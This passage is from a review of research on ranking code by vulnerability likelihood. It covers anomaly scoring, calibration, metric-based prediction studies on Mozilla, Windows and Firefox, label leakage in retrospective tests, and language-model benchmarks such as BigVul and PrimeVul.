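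### Scoring code by how unusual it is

Wang and colleagues don't ask the model about vulnerabilities at all. Their system, ANVIL, relies on the idea that vulnerable code is rare, so a model trained on vast amounts of code should consider it improbable. ANVIL removes one line and has the model fill the gap using the surrounding code, usually the rest of the function. It then adds up four measures to get an anomaly score for the original line:

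- how improbable the model considers the original line, on average per token
- whether the model's line differs from the original
- how the model spreads its probability over candidates for the first token, since vulnerable lines tended to have a moderate spread
- how complex the original line is, measured by the size of its syntax tree

The model needs no labelled vulnerabilities for training, though Wang and colleagues did use a set of them to tune the scoring formula.

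ANVIL ranked a vulnerable line first in 11.7% of 273 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul, in the top three in 31.3% and in the top five in 41.4%. The best figures from three trained detectors were 9.2%, 17.3% and 30.0%. ANVIL did slightly better on 100 vulnerabilities published after the model's training data ended than on PrimeVul, so its results probably weren't just due to memorization of the repaired code.

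These figures describe the order of lines inside functions already known to be vulnerable. A second test, closer to a real search, added 9,273 non-vulnerable functions, for about 360,000 lines in total. ANVIL's area under the ROC curve was 0.618, compared with 0.496 to 0.518 for the trained detectors. At the threshold with the best F1, its recall was 15.6% and its precision 0.62%. The paper's appendix reports that precision for a smaller set of lines, but it only makes sense for the full set, where 0.26% of lines are vulnerable. On that basis, a flagged line was about 2.4 times as likely to be vulnerable as a line picked at random.

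Wang and colleagues report no ranking of functions. Ranking functions by the score of their most anomalous line would favour long functions, which have more lines that might score highly. Anomaly scoring also seems poorly suited to finding missing checks. The flaw in `store_name` is a missing line, and `strcpy(buf, name);` is so ordinary that a model might well reproduce it exactly.

ANVIL is also slow. It takes about a second per line on an Nvidia H100, a high-end AI processor, so processing the Linux kernel on a single H100 would take around sixteen months. The work is easy to divide among many processors, but expensive.

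Wang and colleagues see the scores as more useful for guiding other tools. They tested this with fuzzers, programs that search for crashes by running software on many altered inputs. They removed the third of the starting inputs that did not reach the most anomalous 10% of lines. In 24 hours, the fuzzers triggered an average of 39.6 bugs, compared with 36.2 without this filtering.

### Calibration

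A score is calibrated if it matches how often the prediction is true. Of the functions that a calibrated detector scores at 80%, 80% are vulnerable. To measure the expected calibration error, researchers group predictions by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) gives the example of a model that always gives 100% confidence but is right 20% of the time, which has an error of 0.8.

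Ranking doesn't need calibration. Suppose a classifier trained on Devign, where about 46% of functions are vulnerable, is perfectly calibrated there. In the example program, only 0.02% of functions are vulnerable. If vulnerable and sound functions otherwise look the same in both places, a score of 90% should become about 0.2%, and a score of 80% about 0.1%. The original scores are too high by a factor of hundreds or more, but their order is right. On the other hand, a detector that gave every function in the program a score of 0.02% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking.

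In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) found a similar split between calibration and ranking in practice. They fine-tuned seven models on Devign and tried 13 measures of confidence, with calibration errors from 1.8% to 48.7%. For CodeBERT, the error ranged from 12% to over 35% across several measures, but these measures were almost equally good at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. When accuracy was plotted against the share of low-confidence verdicts discarded, the area under the curve stayed near 0.754. Discarding verdicts at random would give about 0.63, the model's overall accuracy, so the confidence scores were informative but far from perfect.

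Correcting the scores afterwards didn't improve the ranking. For one measure, it cut CodeBERT's calibration error from 12.9% to 2.2% but left the area unchanged. Rathnasuriya and Yang explain that a correction cannot reorder anything if it always maps higher scores to higher scores. Some corrections, though, map a range of scores to one value, which creates ties. Rathnasuriya and Yang ranked verdicts by confidence, and a model can be very confident that a function is sound, so their evidence is only indirect for a shortlist of functions likely to be vulnerable.

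Prompted models tend to be overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that they were overconfident on average across general tasks, especially hard ones. Siddiq and colleagues found the same when models judged the security of code they had written.

Calibration matters when inspections differ in cost, because the agent should sort by probability divided by cost. Suppose one function has a 0.4% chance of being vulnerable and costs $10 to inspect, while another has a 0.1% chance and costs $2. The second has the higher chance per dollar, so the agent should inspect it first. If a model scores them at 40% and 5%, it ranks them correctly by probability, but dividing those scores by cost wrongly puts the first function ahead.

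### Asking the same question twice

A model can also give the same function different verdicts on different runs. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), gpt-5-mini judged the same 8,115 suspicious places in Pillow, an image library, in ten identical scans. It gave 93.1% of them the same verdict every time, but nearly all of those verdicts were that the code was fine. Each scan reported between 125 and 147 problems, and together the scans reported 243 different problems. Only 56 appeared in all ten scans, while 55 appeared in just one. A shortlist from a single scan would therefore depend a lot on chance.

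Models were also inconsistent in other tests. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), an average of 81% of the ten runs for each prompt gave that prompt's most common verdict. None of the models in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) gave consistent results across three runs.

The number of repeated scans that report a place can serve as its score, so a place reported in nine scans out of ten would rank above one reported in two. Repeating the scan also finds more. On average, three of the Pillow scans together recovered 76% of the 243 reports, and five recovered 86%.

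Some evidence suggests that reports that recur across runs are more often correct. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Claude five times each on ten small web applications. They work for Snyk, which sells a static analyser, and used the analyser's findings as the reference. Of the models' 158 findings that matched the reference, 134 appeared in all five runs, compared with 22 of the 161 that didn't match.

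But a model can repeat the same mistake. In one application, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. The function only printed the query and returned an empty list, so there was nothing to attack. In another application, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that Snyk's analyser had missed and that Tal and colleagues think is probably real.

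## Studies of software metrics against projects' vulnerability records

Researchers were ranking code by likelihood of vulnerability well before language models could read it. They tested their rankings on the past: they took an old release of a program, looked up which parts later needed a security fix, and checked whether the code's metrics would have pointed to those parts. A typical study goes like this:

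1. Divide a release into units, such as files, and compute metrics for each one.
2. Label every unit that a later security fix touched "vulnerable", and the rest sound.
3. Use some of the units to train a vulnerability prediction model, a statistical model that estimates which parts of a program are likely to contain vulnerabilities.
4. Score the remaining units with the model and compare the scores with the labels.

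Such a study takes little effort and can cover thousands of files because nobody has to search for new vulnerabilities. Researchers later kept the labels and the comparison but replaced the metrics with the text of the code, which led to fine-tuned language models such as LineVul.

### From imports to word counts

In *Predicting Vulnerable Software Components* (2007), Neuhaus, Zimmermann and colleagues studied Mozilla, a browser and email suite, as it stood on 4 January 2007. They combined each source file with its header file, which gave 10,452 components, and traced security advisories to fixes in 424 of them, a base rate of 4.1%. They found no correlation between vulnerabilities and complexity, but vulnerable components tended to import the same files and call the same functions. For example, 14 components imported `nsNodeUtils.h`, and 13 of them had needed security fixes. Imports can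 predict vulnerabilities without causing them because they indicate what kind of work a component does, and some kinds, such as running scripts from web pages, are riskier than others.

They then trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a boundary between two groups of examples. They trained it on two thirds of the components and tested it on the rest, using 40 random splits. Average recall was 45% with imports as the input. Average precision was 70% with function calls, a lift of about 17.

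Past vulnerabilities seem to predict future ones rather well in Neuhaus and colleagues' data, although they advised against this approach because it would miss every component with a clean record. By late July 2007, new advisories had led to fixes in 149 components, 81 of which had already needed a security fix before January. A list of the 424 components with earlier fixes would therefore have had a recall of 54% and a precision of 19%, a lift of about 13 without any model. This test was also harder than the classifier's, because it involved predicting fixes that developers had not yet made.

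Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams (2010), in *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack*, tried a wider range of metrics on Windows Vista, which has more than 40 million lines of code. For each binary, a compiled file such as a program or a shared library, they computed size, complexity, number of edits, test coverage and how many of its engineers had left the company. None of these correlated strongly with the number of vulnerabilities. The number of edits had the highest correlation, at 0.29 (1 would be perfect), followed by total lines of code at 0.28.

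A model combining all the metrics had a median recall of only about 20%. The highest median precision for any group of metrics was 67%. The ranking was more useful than the low recall suggests, since 42% to 62% of the ten highest-ranked binaries were vulnerable, depending on the metrics used. A second model, which used only the other binaries that each binary depends on, had a median precision of 60% and a median recall of 40%, so the kind of work a binary does again helped predict whether it was vulnerable.

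Shin, Meneely and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics*, tested models that predict which files are vulnerable. For the Firefox browser, they trained on earlier releases and tested on the next one, which is closer to real use than a random split. They had only one release of the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, so they split it at random. Models that used change history or developer activity had a recall of 68% to 88% on Firefox, with a false positive rate of 17% to 26%. Precision was below 5% on both projects, where fewer than 1.4% of files were vulnerable. In one Firefox release, the combined model flagged 2,640 files. Shin and colleagues calculated that one engineer inspecting a file a day would need more than seven years to get through them.

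Part of the gap between this precision and the 70% on Mozilla comes from the training method. Shin and colleagues randomly discarded non-vulnerable files until there were as many as vulnerable ones, and a model trained that way flags many more files. They also wrongly cited the earlier work as finding 82% of known vulnerabilities in the top 30 *percent* of components, which made it look weaker than it was. The original figure is for the top 30 components out of 3,484, which contained 82% as many vulnerabilities as the best possible choice of 30.

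Walden, Stuckman and Scandariato (2014), in *Predicting Vulnerable Components*, compared metrics with text mining on three PHP web applications. For the text mining, they counted how often each keyword, name and symbol occurs in a file, ignoring their order, and gave the counts to a classifier. The table shows the results.

| Application | Input | Base rate | Recall | Files flagged | Precision | Lift |
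|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drupal | Metrics | 30.7% | 77% | 46% | 52% | 1.7 |
| Drupal | Text | 30.7% | 81% | 43% | 57% | 1.9 |
| phpMyAdmin | Metrics | 8.4% | 66% | 42% | 13% | 1.6 |
| phpMyAdmin | Text | 8.4% | 74% | 43% | 14% | 1.7 |
| Moodle | Metrics | 0.8% | 70% | 32% | 1.8% | 2.2 |
| Moodle | Text | 0.8% | 80% | 29% | 2.3% | 2.8 |

Text mining had higher recall than software metrics on all three applications, although on phpMyAdmin the difference could be due to chance. The models' precision was highest on Drupal and very low on Moodle, but they improved most over random choice on Moodle. In *Combining Software Metrics and Text Features for Vulnerable File Prediction*, a model that used both metrics and text features on the same applications had an average F1 47% higher than the best of Walden and colleagues' models.

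Counting words was a step towards language models because the classifier could use any word in the code, not just the properties a researcher had thought to measure. A model such as CodeBERT also takes word order into account.

The models did not transfer well between applications. In the best case, a metrics model trained on Drupal had a recall of 70% on Moodle while flagging 36% of the files. On phpMyAdmin, the same model had to flag 49% of the files for a recall of 66%, a lift of only 1.3. Walden and colleagues suspect that the mix of flaws explains the poor transfer. Most of the vulnerabilities in Moodle were authorization flaws, while most of those in phpMyAdmin were cross-site scripting. Poor transfer seriously limits the models' use on a codebase with no vulnerability record of its own.

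### Binaries, files and functions

Microsoft's product teams adopted models that predict ordinary defects but not models that predict vulnerabilities. To find out why, Morrison, Herzig and colleagues (2015), in *Challenges with Applying Vulnerability Prediction Models*, repeated the Vista approach on two releases of Windows. For binaries, they got similar results, with precision of about 75% and recall of about 20%. But a Windows binary often has more than a million lines of code, which would take about six months of full-time work to read at a thousand lines an hour. Even when a prediction is correct, most of the work of finding the vulnerability remains.

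The engineers wanted predictions for source files, but when Morrison and colleagues built such models, precision fell below 50% and recall below 20%. The researchers concluded that the models were not yet good enough to act on and might need metrics designed for security.

Shin and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Shin and Williams used complexity metrics to classify individual functions in Mozilla's JavaScript engine as vulnerable or not. The model wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the non-vulnerable functions but missed more than 79% of the vulnerable ones.

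### LEOPARD: ranking functions without training

*LEOPARD* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2019) ranks functions in any C or C++ program without needing a vulnerability record. It uses only counts from a simple analysis of the code.

First it computes a complexity score for each function by adding up four numbers: cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through the function), the number of loops, the number of nested loops and the maximum nesting depth. All functions with the same score go into one bin.

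Then it computes a vulnerability score by adding up eleven more counts. Two concern the function's links with other functions, such as how many parameters it has. Three concern pointers, variables that hold memory addresses and are easy to misuse. The other six concern control structures, including how deeply they are nested, how many `if` statements have no `else`, and how many variables appear in conditions.

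LEOPARD selects the function with the highest vulnerability score from every bin, then the next highest from every bin, until it reaches the share of functions the user asked for. It selects functions with equal scores together. The bins are meant to keep it from missing simple functions with flaws, because complex functions tend to have high vulnerability scores and would come first in a single ranking of all functions.

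LEOPARD's scores measure how easily a programmer could make a mistake in a function, not whether anyone did, as the `store_name` function from the introduction shows. Leaving aside the work it does after the copy, the function has one path and no loops, so its complexity score is 1. Its vulnerability score is 3, for one parameter and two variables passed to `strcpy`. The added length check fixes the flaw, but it also adds an `if` without an `else` and at least one variable in a condition, which raises the vulnerability score to at least 5. The check also raises the complexity score to 2, so the repaired function would be ranked in a different bin.

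On 11 real projects, LEOPARD found 74.0% of the known vulnerable functions by selecting 20% of all functions, a lift of 3.7. At that rate, a selection of 20,000 functions from the example program would include about 15 of the 20 vulnerable ones, a precision of 0.07%. If each inspection cost $10, an agent that picked functions at random from the selection would spend about $13,500 per vulnerability, compared with $50,000 without LEOPARD. That is a good saving from simple code metrics, but an agent that can study only 100 functions would still need a second method to choose among the 20,000.

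Du and colleagues also used LEOPARD's output to guide manual review and fuzzing. They found 22 new bugs, including eight new vulnerabilities, in PHP, FFmpeg and three other programs.

### Do the models just find large, busy files?

An old objection to all these models is that they mostly find code that is large and that people change often. Longer files have more room for flaws, so even if every line were equally risky, sorting files by length would pick out vulnerable files better than random choice. But a reviewer would find no more vulnerabilities per line read.

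Shin and colleagues' Firefox results make it possible to check this, because they report the savings over random choice both in files and in lines. Converted into lift, the savings across releases look like this:

| Metrics used | Lift per file | Lift per line |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 2.6 to 3.6 | 0.97 to 1.08 |
| Change history, developer activity, or all types together | 2.9 to 5.0 | 1.2 to 1.7 |

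The objection is right for complexity metrics. The files they flagged contained 74% to 85% of all the code, and reading those files found hardly more vulnerabilities per line than reading files at random, and in one case fewer. The other metrics kept an advantage after accounting for length, though a much smaller one than the count of files suggests. On the Red Hat kernel, they reduced the number of lines to read by at least 28%, compared with 7% for complexity metrics.

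Good evidence also supports the part of the objection about frequent changes. The number of changes to a file, used alone, met Shin and colleagues' target of at least 70% recall and under 25% false positives in all 80 Firefox tests. No combination of metrics did noticeably better than the best single ones. On the kernel, the number of developers was the only single metric to meet the target in more than half of the tests.

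LEOPARD still favours complex code, although its bins reduce that preference. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions in seven bins, with 500 functions in the simplest bin and then 250, 120, 60, 40, 20 and 10 as complexity rises. If there were no ties, LEOPARD would select 200 functions by taking 34 from each of the five largest bins, which is only 7% of the simplest bin, and all 30 from the two most complex bins. The 200 selected functions would probably contain much more than a fifth of the code, so the lift per line would be lower than 3.7.

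The rankings can still be useful where the effort of an inspection depends little on length. But anyone can sort files in seconds by size or number of changes, so a language model's ranking is only worth paying for if it does better than that.

Some methods use signals other than size. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) uses crash reports, reasoning that if a user can trigger a crash, outside input can reach the code involved. On Windows 8, the 48.4% of binaries that appeared in crash reports contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities, a lift of about 2. A similar study of Firefox, cited in *Improving Vulnerability Inspection Efficiency Using Active Learning*, found 73.6% of the vulnerabilities in 15.8% of the files, a lift of 4.7. Large files may well appear in more crash reports, so size could explain some of the lift.

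### Training on labels from the future

A model trained in 2010 can only learn from vulnerabilities found by then. Researchers can easily break this rule by accident in a retrospective study. A researcher who collects all the labels years later will mark a 2010 file as vulnerable because of a flaw reported in 2014, and the model then trains on information that nobody had in 2010.

The difference can be large because vulnerabilities take so long to find. In Walden and colleagues' dataset, the median vulnerability stayed in the code for 871 days before it was fixed. If a team trains a model two years after a release, and the project's vulnerabilities last as long as those, at least half of the ones introduced in that release are still unfixed, and the team's data labels the affected files as sound. The model therefore has fewer vulnerable files to learn from and is trained to treat some vulnerable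 files as sound.

Jimenez, Rwemalika and colleagues addressed this problem in *The importance of accounting for real-world labelling when predicting software vulnerabilities* (2019). According to *Data Preparation for Software Vulnerability Prediction* (2021), a review of the field, models performed significantly worse when they trained only on vulnerabilities observed before training. The review adds that some organisations fix vulnerabilities without an advisory or bug report, so even an old record may omit vulnerabilities that developers have already fixed.

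Random splits give a model another unfair advantage. Neuhaus and colleagues traced 280 bug reports to 424 components, so some repairs must have touched several components. A random split can put one of these components in the training data and another in the test data, so that the model is tested on part of a repair it has already learned from. The Mozilla, Vista and PHP results all come from random splits and probably overestimate what a team would have achieved at the time.

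Testing on the next release avoids some of these problems, and it shows how unstable the models can be. In two Firefox releases, Shin and colleagues saw sudden drops in performance that a random split would have hidden. They suspect that one drop occurred because the number of vulnerable files jumped after two releases with few, so the pattern the model had learned no longer held. They could not explain the other drop.

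### Updating the ranking after each inspection

The models described so far all rank the code once, and then a reviewer works through the list. In *Improving Vulnerability Inspection Efficiency Using Active Learning*, Yu, Theisen, Williams and Menzies let the reviewer's findings change the list. Their tool, HARMLESS, starts without any known vulnerabilities. A person inspects some files, the tool trains a classifier on the results and suggests which files to inspect next, and the cycle repeats. The method is adapted from tools that help lawyers and medical researchers find relevant documents in a large collection.

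Yu and colleagues tested HARMLESS on 28,750 Firefox files, 271 of which had known vulnerabilities. They simulated each inspection by looking up in the record whether the file was vulnerable. HARMLESS found 60% of the vulnerabilities after 6% of the files were inspected, 80% after 10%, 95% after 20% and 99% after 34%.

The number of inspections needed to find each further vulnerable file rises steeply. If the percentages apply equally to vulnerable files, the first 60% take about 11 inspections each, compared with 106 for random choice, a lift of about 10. The files between 95% and 99% take about 370 inspections each, so finding nearly all the vulnerabilities requires reading thousands of files.

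Unlike a ranking alone, HARMLESS also estimates how many vulnerable files remain, so a team can decide when to stop inspecting. With a target of finding 95% of the vulnerable files, inspection stopped after 30% of all files, with 97% of the vulnerable ones found.

However, the simulated reviewer is unrealistically accurate, because it looks up the answer and so always finds flaws that may have taken real experts years to notice. Yu and colleagues also simulated reviewers who miss half of the vulnerabilities, and had the tool choose half of the inspected files for a second check. Recall at the 95% target fell to 81%, and the number of inspections rose to about 11,230, or 39% of the files. That recall is still much higher than the 50% that one such reviewer would achieve by reading every file.

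An agent could work the same way, since it produces a verdict on every function it studies. But if it often misses a certain type of flaw, it will label the functions with that flaw "sound", and the updated ranking will place similar code lower. The misses in the simulation were random, which is a milder problem.

### Vulnerabilities nobody has found

A retrospective study can show that a ranking would have led reviewers to the recorded vulnerabilities faster than random inspection. It can also compare two rankings on the same record fairly well, if the gaps in the record don't favour one of them. It can't measure how well a ranking finds unknown vulnerabilities, which is what a person or an agent searching for them needs to know.

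Neuhaus and colleagues found that 35 Mozilla components imported the same three files, and 34 of those components had recorded vulnerabilities. The exception was `nsObjectLoadingContent`, which helps load images and applets into web pages. They could not tell whether it was sound or had a flaw nobody had noticed. If a model flags it, the flag counts as a false alarm either way. Undiscovered flaws in components the model doesn't flag also make the reported recall too high.

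A project's vulnerability record also depends on where people have looked for flaws. The four Mozilla components with the most security advisories all dealt with scripts. Scripts from web pages are dangerous, but their reputation also attracts security researchers, who then find more flaws in the code that handles them. A model trained on that record will direct reviewers to the same code, and it will score well against the record even if neglected code elsewhere has just as many flaws.

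Researchers can avoid this problem by publishing predictions and waiting to see whether they come true. The Mozilla team listed ten components that they predicted would be vulnerable on a project page at Saarland University, including parts of the JavaScript engine and the page layout code. Developers later fixed vulnerabilities in five of them. By comparison, about 0.7% of the components with a clean record in January 2007 needed a security fix by late July. Ten predictions are too few for a reliable estimate of precision, and publishing the list may have drawn reviewers to those components.

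## Benchmark tests of language models, from BigVul to PrimeVul

Most tests of language models on this task use the same kind of vulnerability record as the retrospective studies, but have the model judge one function at a time. Researchers collect labelled functions into a benchmark, a fixed set on which different teams can compare their models. BigVul, released in 2020, became one of the most widely used benchmarks. It contains hundreds of thousands of C and C++ functions from open-source projects.

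Fine-tuned models did well on BigVul. StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter code model, had an F1 of 68.26%, and LineVul had a precision of 91% in Zhang and Chen's test. In 2024, Ding and colleagues argued that scores like these owed a lot to faults in the data. They built PrimeVul to remove those faults. On this new benchmark, the StarCoder2 model trained on BigVul had an F1 of 3.09%.

### Why the early scores were high

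Many of the "vulnerable" labels were wrong. Ding and colleagues drew 50 functions with that label from each of several datasets. Three people read each function's code, its commit and the public description of the flaw, then voted on whether the function was vulnerable. For BigVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul, the team instead used an earlier audit by DiverseVul's builders. The table also shows how many vulnerable test functions had a copy in the training data that was identical apart from formatting.

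| Dataset | Correct "vulnerable" labels | Test functions copied from training data |
|---|---|---|
| Devign | 24% | 0.6% |
| BigVul | 25% | 12.7% |
| CVEfixes | 51.7% | 18.9% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 3.3% |
| PrimeVul | 86% to 92% | 0% |

Devign did badly even though its builders paid people to pick out the security commits. Many of those commits did not fix a vulnerability, but the builders labelled every function in them "vulnerable".

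Zhang and Chen later checked all 10,900 of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels by having an agent try to trigger each flaw. They confirmed 40.5%, rejected 43.4% and left the rest undecided. One probable reason their share of correct labels is higher than 25% is that they accepted a label if the function had any real defect, even one that differed from the recorded vulnerability.

One commit to the compression library Zstandard shows how the errors arise. It changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four "vulnerable". In one, the commit added a missing check on the size of the output buffer, and Zhang and Chen confirmed that the old version writes past the end of the buffer. In the other three, the commit only added debugging messages.

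These labelling errors follow a pattern. Functions that change in the same commit tend to come from the same project and do related work, so a classifier can probably learn to recognise them whether or not they contain a flaw. Its predictions then count as correct when they match wrong labels, whereas random errors would lower its score because it could not predict them. LineVul's precision fell from 91% to 47% when Zhang and Chen scored its existing predictions against the corrected labels. The area under its ROC curve fell only from 0.965 to 0.960, because the relabelled functions joined a much larger group of sound ones.

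Copies also raise scores, since a model can memorize the label of a function in its training data. DiverseVul's method for removing duplicates missed copies that differed only in spacing. BigVul even contains identical functions with opposite labels.

Most teams also split their data at random, which gave models the same unfair advantages as in the retrospective studies. The repaired version of a function could even be in the training data while the vulnerable version was in the test set. One commit to QEMU, a program that emulates computers, fixed the same flaw in the same way in several functions, and a random split put some of those functions in the training data and others in the test set. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 earlier evaluations that fine-tuned models, 15 of which used random splits.

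### Building PrimeVul

Ding and colleagues built their dataset in five steps:

1. They merged the security commits in BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul. They left out Devign because so many of its commits had nothing to do with security.
2. They stripped spaces, tabs and line breaks from every function, compared the results and kept one copy of each.
3. They applied the two labelling rules from the introduction: a "vulnerable" function had to be the only one that a security commit changed, or the US National Vulnerability Database had to name it. Naming its file was enough if the commit changed no other function there.
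4. They labelled the repaired versions "benign", along with the functions that the same commits left unchanged.
5. They sorted everything by date. The oldest 80% became training data, the next 10% was for tuning and the newest 10% was for testing. Functions from one commit always stayed together.

PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions from 755 projects, covering 140 types of flaw. Zhang and Chen checked 6,004 of the functions labelled vulnerable and confirmed 92.2% of the labels. But the labelling rules favour flaws that a programmer can repair in one function, so the dataset probably has too few flaws that involve several functions.

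### Two stricter measures

PrimeVul introduced two measures. One, the Vulnerability Detection Score, is the share of vulnerable functions a model misses when its threshold is set to flag at most 0.5% of benign functions. A lower score is better, and a score of 89% means that the model catches 11% of the vulnerable functions.

The second measure is a paired test, in which a model is given the vulnerable and the repaired version of a function and labels each as vulnerable or not. Ding and colleagues used only pairs whose two versions share at least 80% of their text, which left 564 pairs in the test set. The table shows how often each of the four possible outcomes occurred for GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time and reasoned step by step before answering.

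| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Repaired version | GPT-4 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Flagged | Cleared | 12.94% | 22.70% |
| Both flagged | Flagged | Flagged | 54.26% | 26.24% |
| Both cleared | Cleared | Cleared | 24.47% | 26.42% |
| Reversed | Cleared | Flagged | 8.33% | 24.65% |

Only the first outcome counts as a success. Guessing by coin flip should get 25% of pairs right in the long run, and Ding and colleagues' random guesses came close.

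### The results in 2024

Ding and colleagues fine-tuned five open models with 60 million to 7 billion parameters. All five lost most of their F1 score when tested on PrimeVul instead of BigVul. Training on PrimeVul helped, but StarCoder2 still reached an F1 of only 18.05%.

Part of StarCoder2's fall in F1 from 68.26% to 3.09% comes from a badly placed threshold. Judging from its accuracy and F1, the model trained on BigVul flagged only about 83 of PrimeVul's 25,911 test functions, 12 of them correctly. The Vulnerability Detection Score avoids this problem by resetting the threshold. The loss is still severe by that measure. StarCoder2 caught 31% of the vulnerable functions on BigVul and 3% on PrimeVul, or 10% after training on PrimeVul.

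CodeBERT, which has only 125 million parameters, did best at the 0.5% limit but still missed about 89% of the vulnerable functions. Ding and colleagues also tried contrastive learning, which trains a model to push its internal representations of vulnerable and benign functions further apart, but it made little difference.

The fine-tuned models classified between 1% and 3% of the pairs correctly, mostly because they labeled both versions as not vulnerable. GPT-4 did best, at 12.94%. Ding and colleagues concluded that this result was no better than random guessing and that detecting vulnerabilities would need fundamentally new approaches.

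### What "near chance" covers

That conclusion applies only to the pairs. The same study shows that language models can distinguish vulnerable code from other code. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, CodeBERT caught 11% of the vulnerable functions in the full test set, so it flagged them about 22 times as often as benign ones. This is a lift of 14 on PrimeVul and about 22 in a program where vulnerabilities are rare, as the section on base rates explained.

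CodeBERT's results on the two tests show that it had learned something about which functions tend to have vulnerabilities, but almost nothing about whether a flaw had been repaired. At its ordinary threshold, it flagged 74 of the 564 vulnerable versions in the pairs and 68 of the 564 repaired versions, so it could barely distinguish them. But its accuracy and F1 on the full test set imply only about 223 false alarms among 25,216 benign functions. CodeBERT therefore flagged 12% of the repaired versions but only about 0.6% of the other benign functions.

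Making a shortlist mostly requires the first of these abilities, because it never involves choosing between a function and its repaired version. An agent that then studies a shortlisted function must determine whether a check is missing, and the paired test is much more relevant to that step.

GPT-4's low score on the pairs partly reflects how often it gave both versions the same verdict. It did so in 79% of pairs, so it could not have got more than 21% right. Random guessing would get 25% right, because it gives different verdicts on half the pairs and is correct on half of those. On the 120 pairs where GPT-4 did give different verdicts, it got 73 right and 47 the wrong way round. That is slightly better than guessing, but a model this accurate would not save an agent much work.

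Ding and colleagues ran the GPT models only on the pairs to save money, so their study doesn't show how well GPT-4 would have ranked the full test set.

### Paired scores since 2024

Newer models have not done much better on the pairs. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* tested seven larger or better-known models on 200 PrimeVul pairs in 2026. It asked for each verdict three times and used the majority. Here are five of them:

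| Model | Both right | Reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 18% | 4% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 4% | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 11% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9% | 4% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8% | 1% | 66% |

With 200 pairs, each score could be off by about five percentage points. Qwen3-8B ranks near the top, which is surprising for a small open model that can run on a good desktop computer. It ranks there because it gave the two functions in a pair different verdicts more often than the other models did, but many of those pairs were reversed, with the vulnerable function judged safe and the fixed one judged vulnerable.

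A better measure subtracts the number of reversed pairs from the number with both verdicts right. A model that flags functions at random would then score zero on average, however often it flags them. *AEGIS* (2026) uses this measure on a larger set of 1,000 pairs from several sources, where Claude Opus 4.8 got 177 pairs right and reversed 19. When it gave the two functions in a pair different verdicts, it was right 90% of the time, but it gave both the same verdict in 80% of pairs.

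Of the 68 models tested on this larger set, 37 had a net score indistinguishable from zero. Nearly all of them labeled both versions of a function the same way more often than two independent guesses would, so the models were responding mainly to the text that the versions share.

F1 was almost useless for comparing models on the pairs. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, its correlation was 0.86 with the share of pairs where the model flagged both versions, but only 0.16 with the share of pairs the model got right. In the table above, GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 but got the fewest pairs right.

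The limit on reasoning length doesn't seem to explain the low scores on PrimeVul. The benchmark's original settings stop a model after 1,024 tokens of step-by-step reasoning, which is very little for a modern reasoning model. With the limit raised to 32,768 tokens, GPT-5.2 scored 8.9% on 90 pairs, up from 6.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Security training did not help in this test either. Seven models with such training had net scores between about −3 and +4 percentage points. One of them, OpenVul-Qwen3-4B, flagged 96% of all functions and got 4.4% of pairs right, compared with 18.1% for the general model it was built from.

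This may be partly because the test asks only for a yes or no. *From SFT to RL* (2026), which studies how to train such models, counts a vulnerable function as found only if the model also names the right cause. When answers are judged this way, larger models score higher. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 22.5% of pairs right, compared with 7.5% for Qwen3-4B. A 4-billion-parameter model trained for the task reached 21.1%.

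*From SFT to RL* also points out that a "repaired" function is known to be free of only one flaw, so flagging it is not always a mistake. For instance, Zhang and Chen triggered an overflow in both the old and the repaired version of a function in DiverseVul. Nobody has measured how many of the flags counted as false alarms on the pairs are real vulnerabilities, and the number probably grows as models get better at finding vulnerabilities.

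Systems that make several model calls or read more code have scored higher than one model reading one function. In *VulAgent* (2025), agents running on GPT-4o got 17.5% of PrimeVul pairs right from the function alone and 28.7% with the surrounding code, which suggests that missing context explains some of the failures. A system by Yongchao Wang and Zhiqiu Huang (2026), which first describes how the code should behave, reached 64% on 435 pairs, by far the best credible result.

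*TREAT* (2025) reports a much higher figure, with GPT-4.1 judging both versions correctly in 90.8% of pairs. This is hard to believe, because it means at least 90.8% of the individual verdicts were right, while the best model on *TREAT*'s own single-function PrimeVul test, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 69.5%. The result also conflicts with every other study here, so it deserves little weight until somebody explains it.

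Scores from different years are harder to compare for two reasons. Later studies such as *Reva* (2026) use a smaller set of 435 test pairs, so their results are not exactly comparable with GPT-4's from 2024. Most of the pairs were also public before the newer models were trained, so the repairs may have been in their training data. If anything, that should have raised the scores, so it cannot explain why they are low. To avoid this problem, Li and colleagues collected a second test set from commits made after their models' training data ended.

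### Verdicts on single functions

Other recent studies test functions one at a time but use about as many vulnerable functions as non-vulnerable ones. Li and colleagues warn that such balanced tests greatly overstate precision, so recall and the false positive rate are more useful here.

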